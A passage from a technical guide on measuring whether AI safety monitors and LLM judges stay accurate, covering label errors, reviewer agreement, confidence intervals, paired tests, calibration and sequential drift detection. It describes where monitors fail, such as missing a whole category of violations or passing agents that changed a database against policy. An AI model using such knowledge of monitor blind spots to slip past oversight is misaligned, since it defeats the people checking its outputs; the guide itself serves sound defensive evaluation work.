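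Some of the original labels were probably wrong. But the adjudicators could read the models' reasons before they decided, so a persuasive explanation may have swayed them. They also reviewed only disputed items, so they missed any mistake that both models shared with the original label. If a deployer rechecks only the items on which its monitor disagrees with the reference label, the monitor's measured accuracy can rise but not fall. Disagreement between the human reviewers is a safer reason to recheck a label.

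### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers will agree on some items by luck, especially if both call nearly everything acceptable. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond that. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose reviewers A and B label 100 outputs as follows:

| | B: violation | B: acceptable | Total |
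|---|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: acceptable | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 outputs, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each reviewer calls 30% of the outputs violations. By chance, both would say "violation" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of outputs and "acceptable" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%, so *p*ₑ is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

Kappa depends on how common violations are in the set. If the reviewers had agreed on 5 violations and 75 acceptable outputs, and had split the other 20 as before, they would still agree on 80. But chance agreement would rise to 0.745 and kappa would fall to about 0.22. A report should therefore give raw agreement, kappa and the underlying counts.

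Im's two annotators ran into this effect. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 84.2% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.686. They agreed on whether it had complied with the policy in only 65.0% at first. After they met to clarify the criterion and relabelled the conversations independently, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was still only 0.306. Both had started to answer "compliant" more often, which also raised the agreement expected by chance.

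Reviewers agree more often when the question is clearer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, two annotators agreed on whether the model had complied for all 100 responses. If reviewers often disagree about a category, the policy probably needs a more precise rule or more examples before anyone tests a monitor on that category.

Agreement between people also helps to interpret a monitor's score. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between an LLM judge and a human on one question, which looks mediocre by itself but is close to the 0.54 between two humans. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the corresponding figures were 0.71 and 0.76. Krippendorff's alpha serves a similar purpose for three or more reviewers, and *Tiny Moves* (2026) used it to compare two humans and a judge.

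### Keeping the set out of training

Nobody should use the reference set to train the monitor, choose its threshold or supply examples for its prompt. *Who Drifted* keeps its human-labelled items out of all calibration of the main monitor, and Sandoval and Topcu score each repair on items they did not use to fit it. An engineer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the reference set has fitted the prompt to that set, even if none of the set's items appear in the prompt, so prompt development needs its own labelled items.

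A deployer also reveals the items to the provider whenever it tests a hosted model on them. In discussing proposed disclosure rules, Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers could optimise for known tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the items or keeping some private, which they concede would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Within a company, it helps to limit access to the set, log each use and search new training data for copies and close paraphrases of its items.

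### What label errors do

Even experts make labelling errors. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites expert disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing.

Suppose that 5% of the items labelled as violations are in fact acceptable. The monitor in the example catches 90% of the real violations and flags 1% of the mislabelled items, so its measured recall is

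0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.8555

or about 85.6%. If the deployer requires a recall of at least 85%, the monitor barely passes. With 6% of the labels wrong, it would measure 84.7% and fail, although its real recall is still 90%.

That calculation assumes that the mislabelled items look like ordinary acceptable outputs to the monitor, but they are more likely to be borderline. If the monitor flags half of them, its measured recall is 88%. If it makes the same mistake as the reviewers and flags them all, its measured recall is 90.5%, slightly above its true recall.

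Violations that reviewers overlook can inflate the monitor's measured recall much more. Suppose a sample contains 100 violations and the reviewers miss 10. If the monitor misses the same 10, its measured recall is 100%, although its true recall is 90%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* makes the same point about medical tests, whose measured sensitivity (recall) can be too high or too low depending on whether the test and the reference err on the same patients. An LLM judge closely related to the monitor is a risky source of labels because it may miss the same violations.

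Labeling errors do the most damage when violations are rare. Foody shows that they make measured recall depend on the base rate, which it otherwise should not. Suppose reviewers label a full day of the example's traffic, find all 100 violations and wrongly mark 1% of the acceptable outputs as violations. They produce 999 false violation labels and 100 true ones. The monitor flags 90 of the real violations and about 10 of the mislabeled outputs, so its recall appears to be 100 out of 1,099, or 9%, rather than 90%. If a second reviewer checks every violation label and makes independent mistakes at the same rate, only about 10 of the 999 false labels remain.

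A deployer who knows how often reviewers make errors can correct for them. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives formulas for medical tests. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of violations and 98% of acceptable outputs, and they label 206 of 1,000 items as violations and 794 as acceptable. The estimated true number of violations is (1,000 × 0.98 − 794) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1), which is 200. The deployer has to estimate the reviewers' error rates first, for example by having a more expert panel relabel a sample. Correcting the monitor's recall also requires knowing whether the monitor and the reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same items.

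Detecting a change is easier than measuring the true level. Suppose the monitor's real recall falls from 90% to 80%, with the same 5% label error. Its measured recall falls from 85.55% to 76.05%, a drop of 9.5 points instead of 10. The error distorts both results in nearly the same way as long as the items and labels stay the same.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) describes a similar effect in a safety test for models that read images and text. If a fraction ε of the labels in its comparisons are swapped at random, the measured difference shrinks on average to 1 − 2ε times its true size, or 90% when ε is 5%. According to the paper, errors related to the score could enlarge the difference instead. A monitor's measured recall will also fall if the monitor improves by no longer flagging the mislabelled borderline items. Someone should therefore read the items whose verdicts changed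 before concluding that the monitor has drifted.

### The chain of references

A shop can trust its scale because a technician tested it with weights that a laboratory had compared with more accurate weights, and so on up to a national standard. Metrologists call this traceability. JCGM's entry *2.41 metrological traceability* requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty".

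A monitor can have a similar chain. An expert panel interprets the policy and settles hard cases, and its decisions determine the labels in the reference set. The deployer tests a more capable and expensive LLM judge (the strong judge) on that set, then uses it to check the cheap monitor on more outputs than people could label. At the prices in *Who Drifted*, scoring 100,000 outputs costs about $20 with the cheap monitor and $156 with the strong judge.

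| Link | Where uncertainty enters |
|---|---|
| Written policy → expert panel | Ambiguous rules; disagreement among the experts |
| Expert panel → reference set | Labelling mistakes; too few items in some categories; items that no longer resemble the traffic |
| Reference set → strong judge | The judge's errors; variation between runs; changes to its model or prompt |
| Strong judge → cheap monitor | Which outputs the judge scores; mistakes that the judge and monitor share |

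Using a strong judge to label outputs for testing a cheap monitor adds uncertainty, because the judge makes errors too. Suppose the judge detects 95 of 100 violations and the monitor catches 90% of those, or 85.5 on average. The monitor may also catch anywhere from none to all of the five that the judge missed, so its real recall is between 85.5% and 90.5%. Testing the monitor directly on the reference set avoids this added uncertainty, so the strong judge is worth using only where the deployer needs more labels than people can supply.

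In Im's study, the judge rarely contradicted itself but agreed poorly with people. People identified 11 conversations in which the agent had changed the database against policy, and the judge passed all 11. A stronger judge still passed 6. With the policy in its prompt, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that people considered correct. A simple rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred also caught all 11. It used no language model but needed part of the answer key. Even a strong, consistent judge should have to pass a test on human labels before anyone uses it as a reference.

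The comparison with metrology has limits. Unlike a workshop that relies on the kilogram, a company can rewrite the standard at the top of its chain, which is its own policy. Also, "violation" is a category, not a quantity. JCGM (2023) added several entries on examining such categories to its draft fourth edition, drawing mainly on a vocabulary for clinical laboratories. JCGM also requires the description of a reference to include the time of its use, and this requirement carries over directly. A statement such as "tested against the reference set" needs the version of the set, the version of the policy and the date.

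### Frozen and refreshed labels

If the deployer changes the reference set every month, it cannot tell whether a different result comes from the monitor or from the set. If it never changes the set, the items will gradually stop resembling the traffic and the labels may no longer match the policy. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The permanent set can include anchor items, whose labels are frozen and which the monitor rescores at regular intervals.

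A new policy, a new monitored system, an unfamiliar kind of attack and a leak of the items are good reasons to refresh the reference set. When Sandoval and Topcu repair a monitoring layer after a new kind of attack, they add that attack to the reference traffic at the rate at which it set off the alarm.

Correcting individual labels is simpler. The deployer should issue a new version of the set and keep the old one, noting who changed each label and why. If a label was wrong when it was assigned, the deployer can use the saved scores to recalculate every earlier result. If the label changed because the policy did, earlier results should stand, since the old label was right under the old policy.

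Replacing a large part of the set requires an overlap, a period in which the deployer uses both sets:

1. Build the new set with the same procedure as the old one. Have the current reviewers also relabel a sample of old items without seeing the earlier labels.
2. Score both sets with the same version of the monitor and the same settings, within a few days.
3. Record the difference in recall and false-positive rate for each category, and use the relabelled items to judge how much of it comes from a change in the reviewers' standard.
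4. Make the new results the baseline, then retire the old set from regular use. Keep its items, labels and scores.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias* gives similar advice for research on hosted models. Anyone who merges data from different dates should first collect some matched items again and report how far the results have moved.

Suppose the monitor has a recall of 90% on the old set and 84% on the new one. Since the monitor was the same, the six-point gap comes from the items or their labels. If its successor later scores 88% on the new set, it has improved by four points. Had the deployer not run the old monitor on both sets, they would have compared 88% with 90% and seen a decline. But adding six points to every future result to make it comparable with the old ones would be a mistake, because the gap was measured on one version of the monitor and could be larger or smaller for another.

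## Testing the monitor on labelled outputs

To test a monitor, the deployer runs it on the reference set and compares its verdicts with the labels and with the verdicts in the baseline record. The comparison with the labels gives the monitor's current recall and false-positive rate, which the deployer checks against the written requirement. The comparison with the baseline shows how far the monitor has changed since it went into use. A monitor can pass one comparison and fail the other. For example, a monitor whose recall has fallen from 97% to 90% still meets a requirement of 85%, but the drop shows that something has gone wrong.

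A single test has five steps:

1. Write down the required recall and false-positive rate, and the smallest change worth detecting, before anyone sees a result.
2. Score every reference item with the monitor exactly as it runs in live use.
3. Repeat the run several times with the same settings.
4. Calculate recall and the false-positive rate at the operating threshold, overall and for each category, with confidence intervals.
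5. Compare each item's verdict with the baseline verdict on the same item.

### Scoring the items as in live use

The test must use the same prompt, parser, length limit and threshold as the live monitor, and must handle replies that the parser cannot read in the same way. If the live system lets an output through when the monitor's reply is unreadable, then an unreadable reply to a violating output counts as a miss.

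Evaluations often leave out replies that contain no usable verdict. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares 35 safety classifiers and grades each one only on the items for which it gave a usable verdict. On one dataset, this excluded 36 of 852 items for one classifier and 39 for another. The paper acknowledges that this can raise a score but never lower it, compared with counting the failures as errors. Suppose a monitor catches 164 of 200 violations, misses 20 and gives unreadable replies on 16. If the deployer drops the 16, measured recall is 164 out of 184, or 89%, but the live system stops only 82% of violations.

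The deployer should also count verdicts at the threshold the monitor actually uses. Xiao (*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, 2026) examined 21 published configurations of DonkeyRail, a classifier that looks for malicious instructions copied from one AI agent to another. The published error rates came from interpolating along a curve of possible thresholds. When Xiao applied the stated threshold and counted the verdicts, the false-positive rate changed in 19 of the 21 configurations.

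AUROC measures only the ranking of outputs, so it can't replace the count. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but many more acceptable outputs cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set activation probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model that each probe reads without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which in the running example would mean about 15,100 false flags a day instead of 999. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases.

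Shire and Kim also compared ways to detect large changes in the false-positive rate, using many combinations of update and network layer. A rule based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half. Estimating the rate from stored harmless prompts flagged 91.8% of those cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others.

### Repeating the run

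As with the baseline, the deployer needs repeated runs, because a monitor built on a language model can change its verdict on an item by chance. Setting the model's temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the share of verdicts that flipped fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four newer judges ten times each at temperature zero. Each judge's version stayed the same throughout, yet flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Because the rate varies so much between judges, a deployer has to measure it for its own monitor. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

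The repeated runs show how much disagreement with the baseline to expect without drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* applies the same idea to its whole method by comparing two samples from the same model and checking whether the method reports a change when there is none.

The deployer should not combine the runs by majority vote unless the live monitor also votes. A violation that the monitor flags in 80% of single calls would win a majority of five calls 94% of the time, so voting would test a better monitor than the one in use. It is more accurate to average recall over the runs, and to choose one run in advance for the item-by-item comparison. More runs reduce the noise in the monitor's replies but cannot make up for too few items, because scoring 200 violations five times still tests the monitor on only 200 violations.

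### Confidence intervals

Suppose the reference set contains 200 violations. At baseline the monitor caught 180, a recall of 90%. The current monitor catches 164, or 82%.

Another 200 violations of the same kind would give slightly different figures. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* items, the Wilson interval works well even when *p* is close to 0 or 1:

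(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The interval for recall runs from 85.1% to 93.4% for the baseline and from 76.1% to 86.7% for the current monitor. If the deployer requires a recall of at least 85%, the baseline result narrowly supports the claim that the monitor met the requirement. The current result is less clear, because the measured value is below 85% but a true recall of 86% would also be consistent with the data. The written requirement should therefore state whether the measured value or the lower end of the interval has to reach 85%. The lower end is the better choice for a safety monitor, because the monitor then passes only if the data support a recall of at least 85%.

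Estimating the false-positive rate takes far more items. If the monitor flags 10 of 1,000 acceptable outputs, the interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. At the example's volume, that is about 540 to 1,830 false flags a day. With 100 flags among 10,000 outputs, the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Acceptable outputs are plentiful, so most of the effort goes into labelling them.

These formulas hold only if the items are independent, and in reference sets they often aren't. Red-teamers tend to write several variants of one attack, and a monitor that misses one variant will probably miss the others. Suppose the 200 violations are 40 attacks in five variants each, and the correlation between verdicts on variants of the same attack is 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what the formula gives, the same as for about 67 independent violations. A common remedy is to calculate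 the interval by resampling whole families of related items. Xiao did this for a classifier that had caught 11 of 19 working attacks, a recall of 58%, and got an interval from 35.0% to 76.9%.

### Comparing the runs item by item

The intervals for 90% and 82% overlap, but that doesn't mean that the monitor is unchanged. A direct test of the difference is more sensitive. The simplest treats the two runs as separate samples of 200. The pooled recall is 344 out of 400, or 86%, and

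*z* = (0.90 − 0.82) / √(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 200) = 2.31

This gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the monitor had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur in about 2% of such comparisons.

But the two runs used the same 200 violations, so the deployer can also see what happened to each one:

| | Current monitor caught | Current monitor missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline caught | 158 | 22 | 180 |
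| Baseline missed | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 28 violations on which the verdicts differ. If the monitor had not changed, each of those would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The current monitor lost 22 and gained 6. The probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

*p* = 2 × Σ C(28, *k*) / 2²⁸, summed over *k* from 0 to 6, which is about 0.004

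So the same totals provide much stronger evidence when the deployer pairs the items. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses this form of the test to compare two language models, explains that pairing controls for the difficulty of the items. The unpaired test has to allow for one run getting harder violations by chance, but here both runs got the same ones. Most were easy enough for the monitor to catch both times and 14 were hard enough for it to miss both times, so those 172 items contribute nothing to the measured change.

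Pairing also makes the estimate of the change more precise. Recall on these violations fell by 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 15 points if the deployer ignores the pairing and about 3 to 13 points if the deployer uses it. The 22 violations that the monitor used to catch and now misses are a good place to look for a cause, and for label errors.

The same test works on the acceptable outputs, where a change means the monitor now flags an output it used to pass, or the reverse. The deployer should run it separately from the test on violations. If all items were pooled in one test, a monitor that now flags less would miss more violations but raise fewer false alarms, and these changes could cancel out.

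### How many violations the set needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a change of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of items needed to detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

σ² = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

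Here ρ is the correlation between the two runs' results on the same item. It is zero for two unrelated samples and about 0.45 in the 200-violation example.

| Fall in recall | Violations per run, unpaired | Violations, paired (ρ = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 200 | about 110 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 | about 380 |
| 90% to 88% | about 3,800 | about 2,100 |

The saving from pairing depends on ρ. In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test. Some common sample-size calculators return the size of one of two separate samples, which makes it easy to miscalculate the number of items a paired test needs. In one of Kotawala's examples, a user who multiplies that figure by 1 − ρ to adjust for pairing gets 515 items, when the correct number is 1,028.

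A small test that finds no change provides little reassurance. With 50 violations per run, the unpaired test would detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of violations caught only about 29% of the time.

Sometimes the deployer has no baseline and wants only to show that recall exceeds some level. If the true recall were 95%, the monitor would catch 59 violations out of 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So a perfect result on 59 violations supports the claim that recall is above 95%, at 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one, it has to catch 92 of 93 to support the same claim. A set of 59 takes little work to label, but a monitor with a true recall of 99% would miss at least one violation, and so fail, in 45% of tests. A larger set that allows a few misses would reject such a monitor less often.

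### Results by category

A pooled result can hide the collapse of a small category. Suppose 20 of the 200 violations are weapon instructions, and a different update produces these results:

| Category | Items | Caught at baseline | Caught now | Lost | Gained | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon instructions | 20 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Everything else | 180 | 162 | 164 | 8 | 10 | 0.81 |
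| All violations | 200 | 180 | 172 | 18 | 10 | 0.18 |

The monitor now misses most weapon instructions, even though its overall recall is 86%. That recall still meets the 85% requirement if the requirement applies to the measured value, and the pooled test shows no significant change.

Gaps like this are common. *BoardSafety* (2026) tested how well six language models judge whether operations on electronics boards are safe. Their accuracy ranged from 66.4% to 84.1% on cases that broke a safety rule, but from 0% to 19.5% on cases that lacked the information needed to decide.

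False positives can concentrate in the same way. In Xiao's test on legitimate replies from one model, DonkeyRail flagged 98 of 192, a false-positive rate of 51%, but the rate for each type of reply was far from 51%. DonkeyRail flagged none of the 48 ordinary replies, 2 of the 48 paraphrases, and all 96 replies in which a user had asked for a quotation or the reuse of a template.

Testing many categories makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the ten categories is tested at 0.5%. The weapon result above is still significant at that level. But in McNemar's test, a category with no newly caught violations needs nine newly missed ones to reach 0.5%, so the monitor could start missing all the violations in an eight-item category without triggering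 the test. The most dangerous categories therefore need more items than their share of traffic would suggest. It is also sensible for a person to review every newly missed violation in those categories, whatever the p-value.

### Testing the scores as probabilities

If people read the monitor's scores as probabilities, rather than using only its flags, the deployer also has to test whether the scores are calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give a medical example of what can happen otherwise. Two models of heart disease risk ranked British patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. Doctors traditionally treat patients whose risk is above 20%. By that rule, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second would select 206 because it overestimated the risk.

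The basic tool is the reliability diagram. The deployer sorts labelled outputs into bands by score, then plots the share of violations in each band against the average score. Perfect score calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Suppose a cheap monitor passes suspicious outputs to a second monitor, and people label a random 1,000 of those that the second monitor scored:

| Score band | Outputs | Average score | Violations | Share of violations | Gap |
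|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each band:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share of violations in band *b* − average score in band *b*|

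Here it is 0.063. The average score is 0.265 and 26.8% of the outputs are violations, so comparing only these overall figures would have missed the problem. The scores are too low at the bottom of the range and too high at the top, and these errors nearly cancel in the average.

The sample has to match the traffic where people will use the scores. In a reference set with 200 violations and 1,000 acceptable outputs, one item in six is a violation, compared with one in a thousand in the example's traffic. Probabilities that are correct for live traffic would look far too low on that set unless the deployer weighted the items.

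Rare violations also make some versions of the ECE uninformative, including the one in many papers that compares a classifier's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. In the running example, a monitor that passed every output with 100% confidence would be right 99.9% of the time, so its ECE would be 0.1%. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of models that extract facts from police crash reports, notes that measures of this kind are not very informative when positive cases are rare. For the people who act on the results, it recommends looking at the records the model flags. A deployer can likewise draw a separate reliability diagram for flagged outputs.

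Two further numbers describe the shape of the miscalibration. They come from fitting this equation to the labelled outputs, where *s* is the score and logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)):

logit(probability of a violation) = α + β × logit(*s*)

The calibration slope β should be 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The calibration intercept α should be 0, and a negative value suggests that the scores overestimate the risk. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 at a new hospital, so its predictions were too high and too extreme.

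If each output in the table has its band's average score, the slope β is about 0.65. The intercept is about −0.28 when fitted together with the slope, which seems to indicate overestimation even though the average score is almost exactly right. The intercept is about 0.03 when β is held at 1, and this second intercept is the one to use for judging whether scores are too high or too low overall.

The intercept can be near 0 and the slope near 1 even when the curve strays from the diagonal, so neither number can replace the diagram. Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for drawing the curve with reasonable precision, and suggest using only the intercept and slope for smaller samples.

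### Formal tests of score calibration

An ECE of 0.063 alone doesn't determine whether a monitor passes or fails, so Valentin's "Recipes" paper replaces such figures with formal tests. The tests are for forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are calibrated, the number of outcomes that fall inside them follows a binomial distribution, and the test rejects the forecaster when that number is too far from 90% of the total. Valentin repeats this for intervals of different widths, with a Bonferroni correction. A single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can replace these separate tests. It measures the largest gap between stated and observed coverage at any width, and with 365 forecasts it rejects at the 5% level if that gap exceeds about 0.071.

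A monitor's labels are yes or no, so the recipes do not fully apply. The binomial count still works, at least roughly, if the deployer applies it to each score band. In the lowest band of the table, an average score of 0.05 implies about 30 violations among 600 outputs, but there were 48. If the scores were calibrated, a count at least that high would happen by chance about once in a thousand tests.

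Two of Valentin's refinements are useful here. The first is to test only for errors in the dangerous direction. For a monitor, that usually means more violations than the scores imply, as in the two lowest bands. Scores in the top band are too high, which wastes reviewers' time but doesn't let violations through. The choice of direction can change the result. In Valentin's weather example, a year of temperature forecasts failed a test for any kind of error because they were slightly biased, but passed a test for intervals that were too narrow.

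The other refinement is to tolerate small errors. No real monitor is perfectly calibrated, so with enough data a strict test rejects every monitor, however small its error. Valentin suggests allowing a margin of 1 to 5 percentage points. With a margin of 2 points, all five bands in the table pass the one-sided test. But a fixed margin is dangerous for a monitor of rare violations, because outputs scored 0.001 could then have a violation rate of 2.1%, 21 times the stated risk, and still pass. In the low bands, the margin should be proportional to the score.

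Valentin's offline tests assume independent observations from the same source, so variants of one attack are a problem here too. The tests also check calibration on average, so a forecaster can pass while being overconfident in some situations and overcautious in others. Valentin addresses this by running the test separately on groups of forecasts. A monitor's forecasts can naturally be grouped by language or category of violation.

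For yes-or-no outcomes, Valentin cites existing tests, including one by Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*. They draw a confidence band around the whole reliability curve, assuming that the true share of violations never falls as the score rises. The band also allows a test that presumes the monitor is miscalibrated unless the data show that its scores are close enough to correct. That suits safety work, because an ordinary test on a small sample passes almost any monitor. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which has low power and doesn't show how the scores are wrong.

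### Why both kinds of test are necessary

A monitor can pass every test of score calibration and still be useless for detection. The monitor in the earlier example, which gives every output the base rate of 0.001 as its score, has an ECE of zero and a reliability diagram with a single point on the diagonal. But it flags every output if the threshold is 0.001 or lower, and none otherwise.

A monitor can also classify outputs correctly and still be badly calibrated. If it scored every violation 0.6 and every acceptable output 0.4, it would make no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, but its ECE would be about 0.4. Real classifiers can come close to this. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine safety classifiers. On a set of jailbreak prompts, one of them, WildGuard, had an F1 score (a combination of recall and the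 share of flags that are correct) of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

Newer classifiers can be much better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a classifier that outputs only a label. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one constant, reduced it to 1.5%. This kind of correction doesn't change how the outputs are ranked, so it cannot help the classifier tell violations from acceptable outputs. The same paper tested a classifier that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When false positives were limited to 1%, this classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall.

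## Repeating the test and finding out what changed

A test on the reference set measures the monitor as it is on the day of the test. The provider may change the model the next day, so the deployer has to keep testing. But each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm, and even a true alarm doesn't show which part of the system changed.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Twelve independent tests a year at the 5% level give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, the same as testing twelve categories at once.

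Some teams rerun the test on all the data so far whenever a new result arrives. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, simulated this with a trial of a reading app that had no effect. The simulated researchers checked the results after every 10 pupils per group and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05. A single test at the end would have given a false positive in 5.1% of trials, but the rate was 19.5% with 10 checks and 37.6% with 100. The rate rises because the difference between the groups fluctuates by chance, and each check is another opportunity for it to cross the significance threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that in theory the false-positive rate reaches 100% if data collection can continue forever.

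*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a published study whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion, partly because her team had looked at the data while collecting it.

Clinical trials deal with the problem by planning their checks in advance and using a stricter limit for each. A trial with one check halfway and one at the end could use limits of about p < 0.005 and p < 0.048, which keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. But this works only if the researchers follow the plan. A live monitor has no final test, and an engineer who hears about a model update will want to run an extra test that day.

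### Control charts

Factories use control charts to track ongoing processes, and a deployer can do the same with a monitor's recall. Suppose the deployer runs the monitor on 200 randomly chosen violations each week and plots the percentage it catches. If the true recall is 90%, the weekly figure has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A standard chart raises an alarm when a result is more than three standard deviations from the expected value, which in this case means below 83.6% or above 96.4%. If the results are normally distributed, false alarms occur about once in 370 weeks.

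This chart detects large drops quickly but small ones slowly. If recall falls to 88%, only about 4% of weekly results will be below the limit, so the alarm will take about half a year on average to go off.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive results. It returns to its starting level whenever the total favours "no change", so a long run of good results cannot offset later bad ones. The similar Page–Hinkley detector can detect a falling score by keeping a running total of how far each result is below the average so far, minus a small allowance for noise. It raises an alarm when the total rises a set distance above its lowest point.

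The difficulty is choosing the alarm level. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo note in *E-detectors* (2022) that many common methods need either a good simulator or a long history of results from before any change. A deployer with a new monitor usually has neither.

### Betting against "no change"

An e-process avoids the need for a long history by treating the test as a series of bets. The deployer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Each new result multiplies the stake by a factor. The deployer has to set the size of each bet before seeing the result. The bets also have to be fair, so that if nothing has changed, the factor averages 1 regardless of earlier results. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, so a large stake is evidence that something has changed.

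The factors are examples of e-values. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook, defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one when the hypothesis under test is true. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, turns this property into a limit on false alarms. If the stake starts at 1, never becomes negative and grows only through fair bets, then

P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

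An alarm level of 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If 10% of gamblers in a fair game could turn a stake of 1 into 20 and then stop, their money alone would make the average stake 2, but in a fair game the average stays at 1.

The inequality covers every moment at which the stake might reach the level, so the deployer can check after each result and stop or continue for any reason.

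The method that Yitao Li proposes in *Who Drifted* applies such bets to an LLM judge. The judge repeatedly scores anchor items, which have frozen human labels. All scores run from 0 to 1, and for each anchor Li calculates a rescaled gap:

*g* = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

If the judge and the human agree, *g* is 0.50. Suppose that the average gap was also 0.50 when the judge went into use. To test whether the judge has become harsher, each anchor multiplies the stake by

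1 + λ(0.50 − *g*)

where λ is the size of the bet. The largest allowed bet here is 2, because the highest possible gap, 1, would then reduce the stake to exactly zero. A larger bet could make the stake negative.

Now suppose the judge becomes 0.10 harsher on every item. The gap falls to 0.45, and with a bet of 2 each anchor multiplies the stake by 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1. If the judge scores one anchor for every five live outputs, the stake grows as follows:

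| Anchors since the change | Live outputs since the change | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 150 | 17.4 |
| 40 | 200 | 45.3 |
| 48 | 240 | 97.0 |
| 49 | 245 | 106.7 |

This example uses an alarm level of 100, as did one of Li's experiments. That experiment tested five scoring criteria for both harsher and more lenient scoring, which required ten stakes. A Bonferroni correction divided the overall 10% limit on false alarms equally among them, leaving 1% for each. At this alarm level, the judge triggers the alarm after 49 anchors, or about 245 outputs.

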